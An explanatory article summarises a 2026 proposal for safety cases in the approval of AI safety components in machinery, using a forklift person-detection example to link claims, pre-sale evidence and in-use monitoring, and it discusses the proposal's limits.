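In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* ("homologation" means official approval), Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) propose a safety case, or structured safety argument, for AI safety components in machinery, which they call an assurance argument. The manufacturer starts with the claim that the product is acceptably safe and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can directly support each one.

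They designed the argument before the July 2026 changes to meet the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act together, but the method does not depend on how the two laws are linked. Neither law requires a safety case, though several technical documents on AI and safety do.

The most useful part of the proposal is its monitoring after sale. The manufacturer attaches safety performance indicators to the claims, each with a threshold that shows when a claim may no longer hold. In the proposal's example, if a system that detects people misses a person in five successive images, the manufacturer must look for the cause and may have to update the system. At ten images a second, five images take only half a second, so the indicator can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

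However, software that misses a person does not detect its own error. Something else has to reveal it, such as a laser scanner or a driver who brakes hard when the software has done nothing. The table shows how a forklift manufacturer could connect claims, evidence and people.

| Claim | Evidence before sale | Check in use |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects people in the stated lighting and postures | Missed detections on pictures the developers have never seen | Driver brakes hard while the software reports nobody |
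| The truck slows down when a camera is blocked | Tests with dirt, tape and failed cameras | Log of blocked cameras and the truck's speed |
| Drivers notice when detection has become unreliable | Experiment with drivers in normal shifts | Time from the warning to the driver's response |
| The warehouse matches the tested conditions | Stated limits on lighting, rack height and clothing | Safety manager checks after every change to the building |

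Such a table shows an assessor which claims rest on human behaviour and whether anyone has tested that behaviour. A manual that tells drivers to stay alert would be poor evidence for the third claim. The last column shows which failures would need a software update and which the warehouse company could correct on its own, for instance by replacing a lamp.

Locherer and colleagues also address the danger that developers will train a network just to pass the test. If a standard test uses a black cylinder to represent a person, the network can learn to recognise black cylinders. They suggest that the certification authority create representative test data that the manufacturer has never seen. The authority could also supervise a project closely during development.

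They propose this approach but report no trial in which a notified body used it to approve a product. They expect large companies to manage the work but think smaller ones might have serious problems with cost and staffing. Monitoring also requires equipment and data connections at the customer's site, which may be impossible or unwelcome. The manufacturer writes the safety case, so it may present favourable evidence clearly and leave doubts in an appendix. An assessor needs the time and skill to look for missing claims.

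A manufacturer that wants to remove the driver would have to revise the same table. The manufacturer would need another way to detect the people its cameras miss, another response to a blocked camera, and someone else to notice that a new rack has hidden the end of an aisle. The scanner might detect those people better than any driver. But to notice changes like the new rack, the warehouse would probably still need a person who walks the floor and can take the truck out of service.
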